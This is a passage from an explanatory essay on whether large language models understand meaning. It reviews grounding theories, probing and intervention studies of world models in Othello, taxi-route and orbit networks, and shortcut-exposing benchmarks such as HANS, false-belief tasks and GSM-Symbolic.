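In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) extend Harnad's symbol grounding problem to systems that compute with vectors instead of symbols. They ask what would make a model's internal states be about things in the world, whether or not anyone interprets them that way. They don't claim that a model with such states would understand anything.

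In their summary of the final version, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions. The internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have favoured the state because it carries that information. Millière and Buckner explain the need for the second condition with a frog. A certain state in the frog's brain is usually caused by flies, but sometimes by bees. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies or bees, and the frog could never be wrong. But if the state evolved because it helped frogs catch flies, its function is to detect flies, and a frog that reacts to a bee has made a mistake.

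Text gives a model indirect information about Paris, because people who knew about the city wrote some of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't consider this indirectness a problem, since most people can think about enriched uranium even though they have only heard or read about it. The condition about function is harder to meet. Training a model to predict text seems to favour internal states that track text rather than cities, but post-training also rewards factual accuracy. If the state that connects Paris with France survives post-training because it helps the model give true answers, its function is to carry information about Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone might be enough in some narrow domains. For example, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game would do better if it kept track of the board.

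Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. Cameras and bodies are unnecessary if text and the right kind of post-training are enough. To show that they are not sufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained on complete recordings of what people see, hear, feel and do. It would learn to predict the next moment of a recording, as a language model predicts the next token, and would have no more direct contact with the world than a language model has. Attaching a language model to a robot just to translate instructions into movements would not help either. They think some newer robots are different, because their training favours internal states that help the robot achieve results in the world.

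This theory could fill the gap in the argument about Claude and Texas. If post-training preserved the activity for Texas because it led to true answers about Texas, that would be a reason to say the activity is about the state and not just the word. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it would allow a model to be wrong about Texas, not just to write something readers find false.

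Lederman and Mahowald object that base models, which have had no post-training, also write text that seems meaningful. It would be odd if "Paris is the capital of France" were about Paris when a chatbot wrote it but not when the chatbot's base model did. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this difference, because they already hold that a state's history helps determine what it is about.

A more serious difficulty is that people who rate answers reward what they believe to be true. Nearly all of them know that Paris is the capital of France, so on that question they reward the correct answer. But if most of them thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, post-training would favour an internal state that matched their mistake, and that state's function would then seem to be tracking what the raters believe. Training with automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether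 it works, avoids this particular problem. On this theory, then, the verdict could differ between subjects, depending on what the training rewarded.

### Answering for what one says

On social accounts of meaning, words have meaning because people use them in a shared practice in which they hold one another to what they say. The philosopher Robert Brandom treats an assertion as a commitment. Someone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France allows other people to rely on it, and owes them reasons if they challenge it. Brandom compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot doesn't know what follows from the claim or what would count against it. A text-only model is almost the opposite of the parrot. It can explain that whatever is red is coloured and that nothing is both red and green all over,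 but it has never seen anything red.

Drawing the right inferences may not be enough, though. Millière and Buckner worry that a model's statistical associations might only simulate inferences, without the force of a rule that binds the speaker. On a social account, a speaker who contradicts themselves has done something wrong and ought to correct it. Within a single conversation, a chatbot can come close to this. If a user insists that the capital of France is Lyon, it can give reasons for saying Paris, and it can withdraw a claim that turns out to be false. But it may tell another user the opposite a minute later, and nobody will hold it to what it told the first. If an airline's chatbot wrongly promises a refund, the passenger will hold the airline responsible.

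Like a model, a printed railway timetable can't be held responsible for its contents, but nobody thinks it is meaningless, because the railway company is responsible for them. A chatbot's words might have meaning in the same way. Responsibility therefore seems to matter more to whether the model itself asserts anything than to whether its words mean anything. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly distinguish between a word referring to something and a speaker referring to it. The case that a model makes assertions would be stronger if it remembered what it had told people, corrected its earlier mistakes, and lost their trust when it didn't.

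## What models represent internally

Apart from theories based on who is responsible for a chatbot's words, most theories of meaning depend on what happens inside the model. So does the sceptical claim that the model contains only a record of which words occur together. Researchers have tested that claim mainly on small transformers that learn a board game, a street map or the orbits of planets. They know exactly what a correct internal representation would contain in these cases, but nobody knows this for English.

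### How to show that a model represents something

AI researchers often call any internal activity a representation if it correlates with something in the input. Millière and Buckner set three stricter conditions. The information condition requires the activity to carry information about some feature. The use condition requires the model to rely on that information to produce its output. The error condition requires a standard by which the activity can be wrong, as the frog's state is when it reacts to a bee.

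Millière and Buckner use grammatical number as an example. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should write "are", because the subject is "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. To test whether the model's internal activity contains information about number, researchers train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones using the activity at one layer, and then try it on new sentences. A high score shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, they erase the information about number and leave the rest of the activity alone. If the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was using that information. Millière and Buckner report that an experiment of this kind in 2022 did impair agreement.

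Suppose the model writes a plural verb for a singular subject. It may represent the subject as plural, or it may represent the number correctly and make the error at a later step. If the probe indicates "plural", researchers can shift the activity towards "singular" and see whether the verb changes. If it does, the mistake looks like a misrepresentation. But this assumes that the activity is supposed to track the subject's number, which the experiment can't establish. Millière and Buckner use the model's training to determine what the activity is supposed to track, as function-based theories do. Training on prediction plausibly favoured this activity because it helped the model produce the right verbs.

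Grammatical number is a property of sentences, so the example doesn't show that a model can represent anything outside language. To find evidence of that, researchers look for world models, which are internal representations that preserve the structure of some domain and guide the model's output. It is easy to find some correspondence between any two complicated things, so a representation counts as a world model only if the model's success depends on that correspondence.

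### A network that learned Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show a disc's current colour, since the disc may have flipped several times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The network, called Othello-GPT, received no picture of the board, no rules and no information about which squares are adjacent. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation,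 Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never started with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves it receives, so they ran the same probes on one for comparison. A two-layer probe got at least 25.4% of squares wrong on the untrained network, but as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained one. A powerful probe might work out the board itself, but it had the same chance to do that with the untrained network, so the difference must come from what training added.

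To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished games and changed the network's activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. For an altered board with eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the moves wrongly included or left out. Measured against the altered boards, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the change to its activity and 0.12 with it. They repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Recall of move sequences can't easily explain that result, because no legal sequence leads to those boards.

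A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, got more than 20% of squares wrong, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in some complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so every disc switches category each turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for the colours. This encoding makes sense, since the rules are the same for both players. The result also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks some information, because the model may encode that information differently from the way the researcher described it.

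With the right categories, changing the board became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues could turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc. More recently, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual network.

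### The bag of heuristics

These experiments show that Othello-GPT represents the state of the board and uses that representation, but not how it computes it. In 2024, researchers who analysed the network's internals concluded that it probably uses many separate rules, each tied to a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, responds when someone has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then makes the network more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule applies only to those squares, so the same arrangement elsewhere needs its own rule. The rule is sometimes wrong, because the discs on B4 and C4 may not be the opponent's, and later layers then have to correct it.

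Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in three of the later layers detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact method, but they saw no need for one to explain their findings.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board was complete. Late in the game nearly every empty square is a legal move, so cruder rules are often enough to predict the legal moves. But changing the represented board still changed the predicted moves late in the game. Measured against the legal moves on the changed board, the predictions averaged 0.11 errors with the change and 1.99 without it. The network seems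 to use the board and the cruder rules together.

Critics argue that a bag of heuristics isn't really a model of the game, because a proper model would go through the moves in order and flip the right discs each time, as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that doing this in one pass would take about as many layers as the game has moves, so an eight-layer transformer can't. But many local rules can together represent the board, if they get the squares right and the network's moves depend on that representation. The objection is stronger as a prediction about errors. Unlike a short program for Othello, a network like this should make mistakes on rare positions where few of its rules apply or where they conflict.

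A stricter definition requires a world model to support planning by letting the system try out moves before making one. Millière and Buckner say there is no evidence that Othello-GPT does this. It would be surprising if it did, since Li and colleagues trained it to make legal moves rather than to win.

### Taxi routes and detours

A network can score almost perfectly on a test of legal moves without tracking the state of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks one at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

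Vafa and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a model tracks the position in a game. The first, compression, is that a model should allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The second, distinction, is that when two sequences lead to different positions, the model should be able to tell which continuations are possible after one but not the other.

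They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each ride had a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". One transformer was trained on the shortest routes between pairs of places, another on slightly varied shortest routes, and a third on random wandering. All three gave legal directions at least 96% of the time for trips they hadn't seen, and 97% of the first transformer's routes were the shortest possible. A probe correctly identified the intersection the taxi had reached in more than 90% of cases.

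On compression, however, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, the one trained on varied routes scored 0.05, and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the share of trips on which the network still produced a valid route.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
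|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The first network is close to what sceptics expect of language models, since it performs very well until something unusual happens. The second is far sturdier, but Vafa and colleagues thought its map was incoherent too. When they tried to draw a street map consistent with its routes, they got streets labelled north-west that ran east and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, the map looked much closer to the real Manhattan.

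The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did better on the same tests. It did well on compression and distinction and handled detours almost perfectly, while a version trained on championship games failed. Most of the debate is about the version trained on random games, and its results are evidence against the bag of heuristics, although Millière and Buckner cite Vafa and colleagues in support of it.

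### A good map and a lost driver

Vafa and colleagues inferred the taxi network's map from the routes it generated. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the map inside the network trained on random routes and found a very good one. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90% success. They could also recover the destinations of 89.2% of the legal turns they tested.

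To test whether the network used this map, Beckmann and colleagues set up trips in which the taxi was one turn from its destination. They then changed the network's activity to represent a different intersection, also one turn away but in another direction. The network gave the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of cases. It never gave that turn without the change, and gave it in 8% of cases when they used the activity for a random intersection. They also found activity that works like a compass pointing to the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

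The routes looked so bad because the network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. When the signal for the taxi's current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network then makes a turn that would be legal there. This tends to happen when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. These conditions hold for 0.1% of positions in training and 5.4% in the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. On this account, the network has a good map but sometimes misidentifies the taxi's position on it.

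The low compression score has a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network failed the compression test on 94 of them, but its activity showed the correct intersection for both routes in all 146. The network made its errors later, while continuing the trip.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every turn, the share of trips with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. This is good evidence for their explanation of the strange map. The evidence is weaker for detours, where the same change raised the success rate only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so most of the failures remained.

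Vafa and colleagues were still right about the networks trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on exact shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on varied ones. A network can navigate Manhattan efficiently with a poor map, as long as every trip resembles the ones in its training data.

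Random wandering seems to have improved the network's map because it took the taxi to places, and in directions, that a sensible driver would avoid. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference. The varied shortest routes contained about 14 times as many tokens as the exact ones, and the network trained on them had about 17 times as many weights, but its map was hardly better.

### Planets without gravity

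Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned why planets move as they do. Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets follow ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

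Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where planets would go next were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in their positions. They then gave it further training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, on the principle that a system that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples. Its predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

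F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't mention distance at all. The same search found the correct law when they applied it to a comparison system that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

Testing the network on force may explain part of the difficulty. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could learn very little about mass from the positions, while the comparison system was given the mass. But that doesn't explain why the network also failed to find a stable role for distance, which can be worked out from the positions.

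Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The network therefore began training with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this from the data. It never learned this well enough to work out accurate distances, let alone a force that depends on distance.

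Liu and colleagues gave a transformer planets' coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network learned to fit an ellipse to a planet's whole path, as Kepler did. When they limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force instead. Under Newton's law, a planet's latest positions are enough to predict the next one, so a short input history favours representing force.

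These changes don't build the law of gravity into the network, and the result refutes the idea that transformers can't learn such laws. But the researchers who chose the changes already knew which law they were looking for. In a field where nobody knows the answer, it would be much harder to tell whether a network that predicts well has learned an explanation, a curve that fits the data, or a mix of shortcuts.

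Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello, asking networks that had learned the game to reproduce the board. When the boards were wrong, they often still had the right set of legal moves. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they were trained on. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi network, which gives similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns. They consider this partly an advantage, because if the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn will still be legal and it has a chance to recover.

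### Models trained on ordinary text

Othello-GPT and the taxi networks were trained only on moves, so they show what transformers can learn, not what ChatGPT or Claude has learned. For models trained on ordinary text, researchers have no complete list of correct positions to compare with the model's activity, so they have to study one small subject at a time.

Geography is convenient for studying internal representations because places have coordinates. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the activity that place names produce in Meta's Llama 2 language models. The probes could predict the approximate latitude and longitude of places they hadn't been trained on. Other probes could predict roughly when historical figures lived or artworks appeared. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of probe to show how poorly the orbit network represented position.

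It makes sense that text would contain a rough map, since people tend to mention nearby places together. The map reflects the Earth's geography, though a sceptic could fairly call it a correlation between words. The evidence that models use this map is weaker. Being able to read coordinates from a model doesn't show that the model uses them when someone asks which of two cities is further north. For example, Beckmann and colleagues could read the latitude and longitude of intersections very accurately from the taxi network, but they didn't show that it uses those coordinates. They showed that it uses the identity of each intersection and the direction of the destination.

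There is better evidence that models use their internal representations when they recall facts. In 2025 research by Anthropic, replacing Claude's internal activity for Texas changed the capital it named. Anthropic also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Much of the activity for smallness and for oppositeness was the same in each language, and it led to activity for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. If the model had only learned which words go together, it would have had to learn each pair separately, "small" with "large" and "petit" with "grand". The shared part was also larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

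Millière and Buckner describe other mechanisms that work regardless of what a text is about. Some language models keep track of which property belongs to which thing by attaching a kind of abstract label to both. Some also have a general circuit for syllogisms, arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". But when the conclusion of a valid argument conflicts with the model's knowledge of the world, that knowledge can override the circuit. Similarly, people are more likely to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion.

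A model can get an exact sum by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, as Claude did for 36 + 59. The last digit, 5, narrows the answer to numbers such as 85, 95 and 105, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to pick out 95. For a sum in the millions, the estimate would still have to be within 5, which is much harder. If models also use this method for long numbers, it could help explain why their arithmetic gets worse as numbers get longer. Vafa and colleagues also cite research by Nikankin and others that found a bag of heuristics behind arithmetic, much like the one in Othello-GPT.

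### When a model describes its own method

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is not reliable. When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude claimed to have carried the one, which matches how people explain addition in its training text but not the paths that Anthropic traced inside the model. Different processes produced the explanation and the sum, and nothing in training would obviously have connected them.

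So-called reasoning models may not avoid this problem, even though they write out their steps before they answer. Writing out steps does help, partly because it lets a model solve problems that are too long for a single pass through the network. But Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right. In some experiments, models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. When a person works through a proof on paper, each line normally depends on the one before. To show that a model's steps work the same way, researchers would have to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

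None of this in itself counts much against understanding, since people can't say how they recognise a face or choose the next word in a sentence either, and they often give confident explanations anyway. But how clearly a model explains long addition is no evidence of whether it uses that method, or any method, to add.

### What a partial world model means for each side

A model trained to predict sequences can learn more than surface patterns. Othello-GPT never saw a board, but it formed an internal representation of one. When researchers changed one disc in that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match. This shows that the model uses its representation, which sceptics could still say nobody had shown for the model of simple robot programs that Jin and Rinard studied.

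Sceptics can still argue that a model may perform very well without representing its subject accurately, and that users will discover this only when something unusual happens. The network trained on shortest taxi routes is a clear example. Both findings come from transformers trained to predict the next token, which supports Millière and Buckner's view that researchers need to examine the trained model.

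The training data made much of the difference in these experiments, which is a reason for some caution about models trained on ordinary text. People mostly write sensible things for a purpose, so their text resembles championship games and direct routes more than random play. But there is far more of it, and it includes arguments, corrections and descriptions of things going wrong. It seems reasonable to expect a model to represent a subject well if people discuss it from many angles, and poorly if they write about it in only a few familiar ways.

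In a 2025 paper on mechanistic indicators of understanding, Beckmann and Queloz suggested distinguishing several achievements that people often conflate. A model might have a concept, which connects the many ways something can appear. It might track the state of something as it changes. Or it might have found a principle that replaces many separate facts. Claude's internal representation of smallness is evidence of a concept, and Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is evidence of tracking. The local rules Othello-GPT uses to compute the board suggest that it has not found the principle, even though it almost always gets the right answer.

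How much this matters depends on which account of understanding we use. On a model-based account, the taxi network trained on random routes understands Manhattan's streets fairly well, because it has an accurate map and uses it. On an ability-based account, it understands them less well, because it gets lost on long trips. People's knowledge is patchy too. Someone can live in a city for years and find their way to work every day but draw a terrible map of it, and we would say they know only part of the city.

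These findings don't refute Bender and Koller's argument about text. Othello-GPT learned how the squares are related and how discs change sides, but if people played the same game with mangoes and coconuts, the lists of moves would be identical, and so would the network. Its internal representation of the board shows that a system can recover more structure from form alone than many critics expected.

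## Tests that set surface cues against meaning

Few people can change a commercial chatbot's internal activity, so most claims about what such systems understand rest on their answers to test questions. A model can get those answers from a shortcut, a surface regularity that yields right answers without the ability the test was meant to measure. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, mention an image-recognition network that was good at recognizing monkeys but labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human. In its training pictures, guitars tended to appear with people and not with monkeys.

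Ordinary photographs would not have exposed this, however many were tested, because the guitar is a good clue in them. To find out what a system relies on, researchers need cases in which the shortcut and the meaning lead to different answers. A system that relies on the shortcut will then do worse than guessing, which is much stronger evidence than a mediocre score.

### Sentences that share their words

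McCoy and colleagues built a test like this for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence entails another. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by identifying who paid whom, or by following the rule that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. The rule gives the right answer here but the wrong one if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

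Systems trained on MNLI, a standard training set for the task, were rarely penalized for using the shortcut. Among its 392,702 examples, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that support the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the first sentence and none in the second, so a system could handle them by learning another shortcut based on "not".

The new test, HANS, covers the shared-words shortcut and two narrower ones. These shortcuts give the wrong answer for half of its 30,000 examples. Under one of the narrower shortcuts, a sentence entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail that the actor danced. Under the other, a sentence entails any complete clause it contains, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail that the artist slept.

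BERT, one of the best models of the time, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, BERT and three other systems were nearly always right when the shortcut worked. When it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT always judged that sentences such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" entailed the reverse, "The lawyer saw the doctor", so it scored zero on those examples. Crowd workers averaged only 76% on HANS, but they made about as many mistakes when the shortcut worked as when it didn't, so they weren't using it. Three linguists averaged 97%.

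BERT may have done badly on HANS even though it could tell a subject from an object. Other tests had found that it was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires that distinction. McCoy and colleagues thought the main problem was that MNLI's examples didn't make clear how to use that distinction in inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on the test. But when they left valid passives out of the extra examples and kept the invalid ones, BERT rejected every valid passive, apparently because it had replaced its old shortcut with a new one.

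BERT still behaves this way after ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a score of 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the misleading shared-words cases. Training designed to counteract automatically detected shortcuts raised the score on the misleading cases to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by less than a point, though the results varied a lot between runs.

Making the model larger was not enough to solve the problem. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that GPT-3, after training on MNLI, did about as well on HANS as RoBERTa, a relative of BERT much smaller than GPT-3. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) skipped the extra training and prompted six base models from the Llama and Mistral families. The models did poorly without solved examples and much better with even one. Contamination, the presence of test items in the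 training data, doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since the team found almost no overlap with HANS in the data for two models they had trained themselves.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave HANS to chatbots without any examples. Their scores on the misleading cases show how much models of roughly the same period differed:

| | Shared words | Unbroken stretch | Complete clause |
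|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat (13B) | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-4 largely avoided the shortcuts that made BERT fail, but other irrelevant features still affected its answers. It scored 85.6% on ordinary MNLI questions. When Yuan and colleagues added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence, its score fell to 54.3%. One of their six phrases, "and history never change", isn't obviously true, so a careful reader might also hesitate over it. But that phrase appeared in only about a sixth of the questions, so it can't account for a drop of 31 points.

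### Choosing the missing assumption

A few months after HANS, Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined a suspiciously good result on a test of argument comprehension. Each question gives a claim, such as "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and a reason, "People can choose not to use Google". The model must pick which of two assumptions connects them. Here the right choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

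In its best run, BERT got 77% right, three points below the average for people without training. This surprised Niven and Kao because the questions require knowledge of the world, such as what a monopoly is, and BERT had only 1,210 examples to learn the task from. They therefore gave BERT only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason. This left no argument to complete, but BERT's best score was still 71%.

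One clue was the word "not". When only one of the two assumptions contained it, that assumption was correct 61% of the time. In the final test questions alone, the figure was only 52%, so BERT must have been using other clues too.

To remove these clues, Niven and Kao added a second version of every question with the claim reversed. In the Google example, the new claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly. The two assumptions stay the same, but the right answer switches from one to the other, so any clue in their wording is wrong as often as it is right. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance.

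Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems right about the model they tested, but their result is weaker evidence of what such a network could learn, because surface clues are the easiest thing to learn from a small set of questions full of them.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer models, including GPT-4.1, on the original questions. They scored between 0.549 and 0.908, where 1 is perfect. The original questions still contain the clues, so a high score is weaker evidence of understanding than it would be on the mirrored version. But these models had no special training on the task, so they had much less opportunity than BERT to learn which words went with the right answers. A more plausible worry is that their training data included the questions, which had been public for years.

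Giving a model only the answer options is still a useful check. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested reasoning models this way, and the models beat chance. Their written reasoning often involved more than simple clues. Someone who sees four options about photosynthesis can make a fair guess at the missing question, and that takes some knowledge of biology. A good score without the question shows that the test partly measures the wrong thing, but it doesn't always show that the model knows nothing about the subject.

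### What Sam thinks is in the bag

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, know or want. Psychologists test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. To say that Sam expects chocolate, a child has to separate Sam's belief from the facts.

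In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of such problems, about as many as nine-year-olds do. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, soon tested small changes to the stories. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read the label, and even when she had filled the bag herself. Ullman argued that these failures should outweigh a high average score, because someone who understood the original story would easily follow the altered ones.

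Kosinski's final paper, published in 2024, used a stricter test. Each of its 40 tasks had eight versions, some about people whose beliefs were true, and to solve a task a model had to get all eight right. The GPT-3.5 model that had scored 93% solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which matched six-year-olds. So Ullman's criticism held for the model he tested, but a newer model did well on a test that made the kind of shortcut he described much less useful.

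Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs, irony, hints and misdirection. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, such as when someone insults a friend's curtains without knowing that the friend has just bought them. Llama 2 seemed to do better than people on the faux pas test.

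Follow-up questions reversed both faux pas results. GPT-4 had been too cautious, declining to answer whether the speaker knew about the curtains because the story didn't state it. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. Llama 2 tended to answer that the speaker didn't know even in stories where the speaker did, so its high score came from a bias that happened to match the original test's correct answers.

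The SimpleToM test, from the same year, measures whether models use what they infer about people's knowledge. In one story, Mary picks up a closed tube of crisps in a supermarket, and the crisps inside are mouldy. GPT-4o could nearly always say that Mary didn't know about the mould. But it correctly predicted whether people in such stories would pay or complain only about half the time, and it correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable in about 15% of cases. Both scores rose above 90% when the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4o could evidently work out what Mary knew, but it often didn't use this unless prompted.

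### When content conflicts with logic

A system that reasons purely by form should do equally well whatever an argument is about, but people don't. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. The argument is invalid, since the same pattern would prove that cats, which also need water, are flowers.

In 2024, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues published a study that tested language models and people on this kind of problem. One test was the Wason selection task, in which people must decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most people get it wrong when the rule is about letters and numbers. They do much better when it is about something familiar, such as not drinking alcohol under the legal age, although the logic is identical. The models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.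 On syllogisms, both models and people were biased towards believable conclusions.

Content affects people's reasoning too, so a model's sensitivity to content is poor evidence that it doesn't reason at all. It also isn't evidence that models reason as people do, since they may have picked up human mistakes from the human-written text they learned from.

The best-known test of this kind for mathematics is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024. They turned 100 school word problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, which suggests they had partly memorised the originals. The strongest models, such as GPT-4o, scored almost the same on both.

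Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but several models subtracted five. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

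Subtracting the small kiwis looks like a shortcut, since solving a school problem normally requires every number given. Schoolchildren learn the same habit for the same reason, and the paper had no human comparison group. The result showed that the models of 2024 were unreliable at ignoring irrelevant facts, but not that their arithmetic on the original problems was only pattern-matching. The smaller drop in o1-preview's accuracy suggests that the weakness was not permanent.

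### The Illusion of Thinking and the replies

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Apple researchers, again including Mirzadeh, used puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

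On easy puzzles, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones and sometimes did worse. They did better at medium difficulty, but on harder puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Many readers took these results as proof that the models weren't really reasoning.

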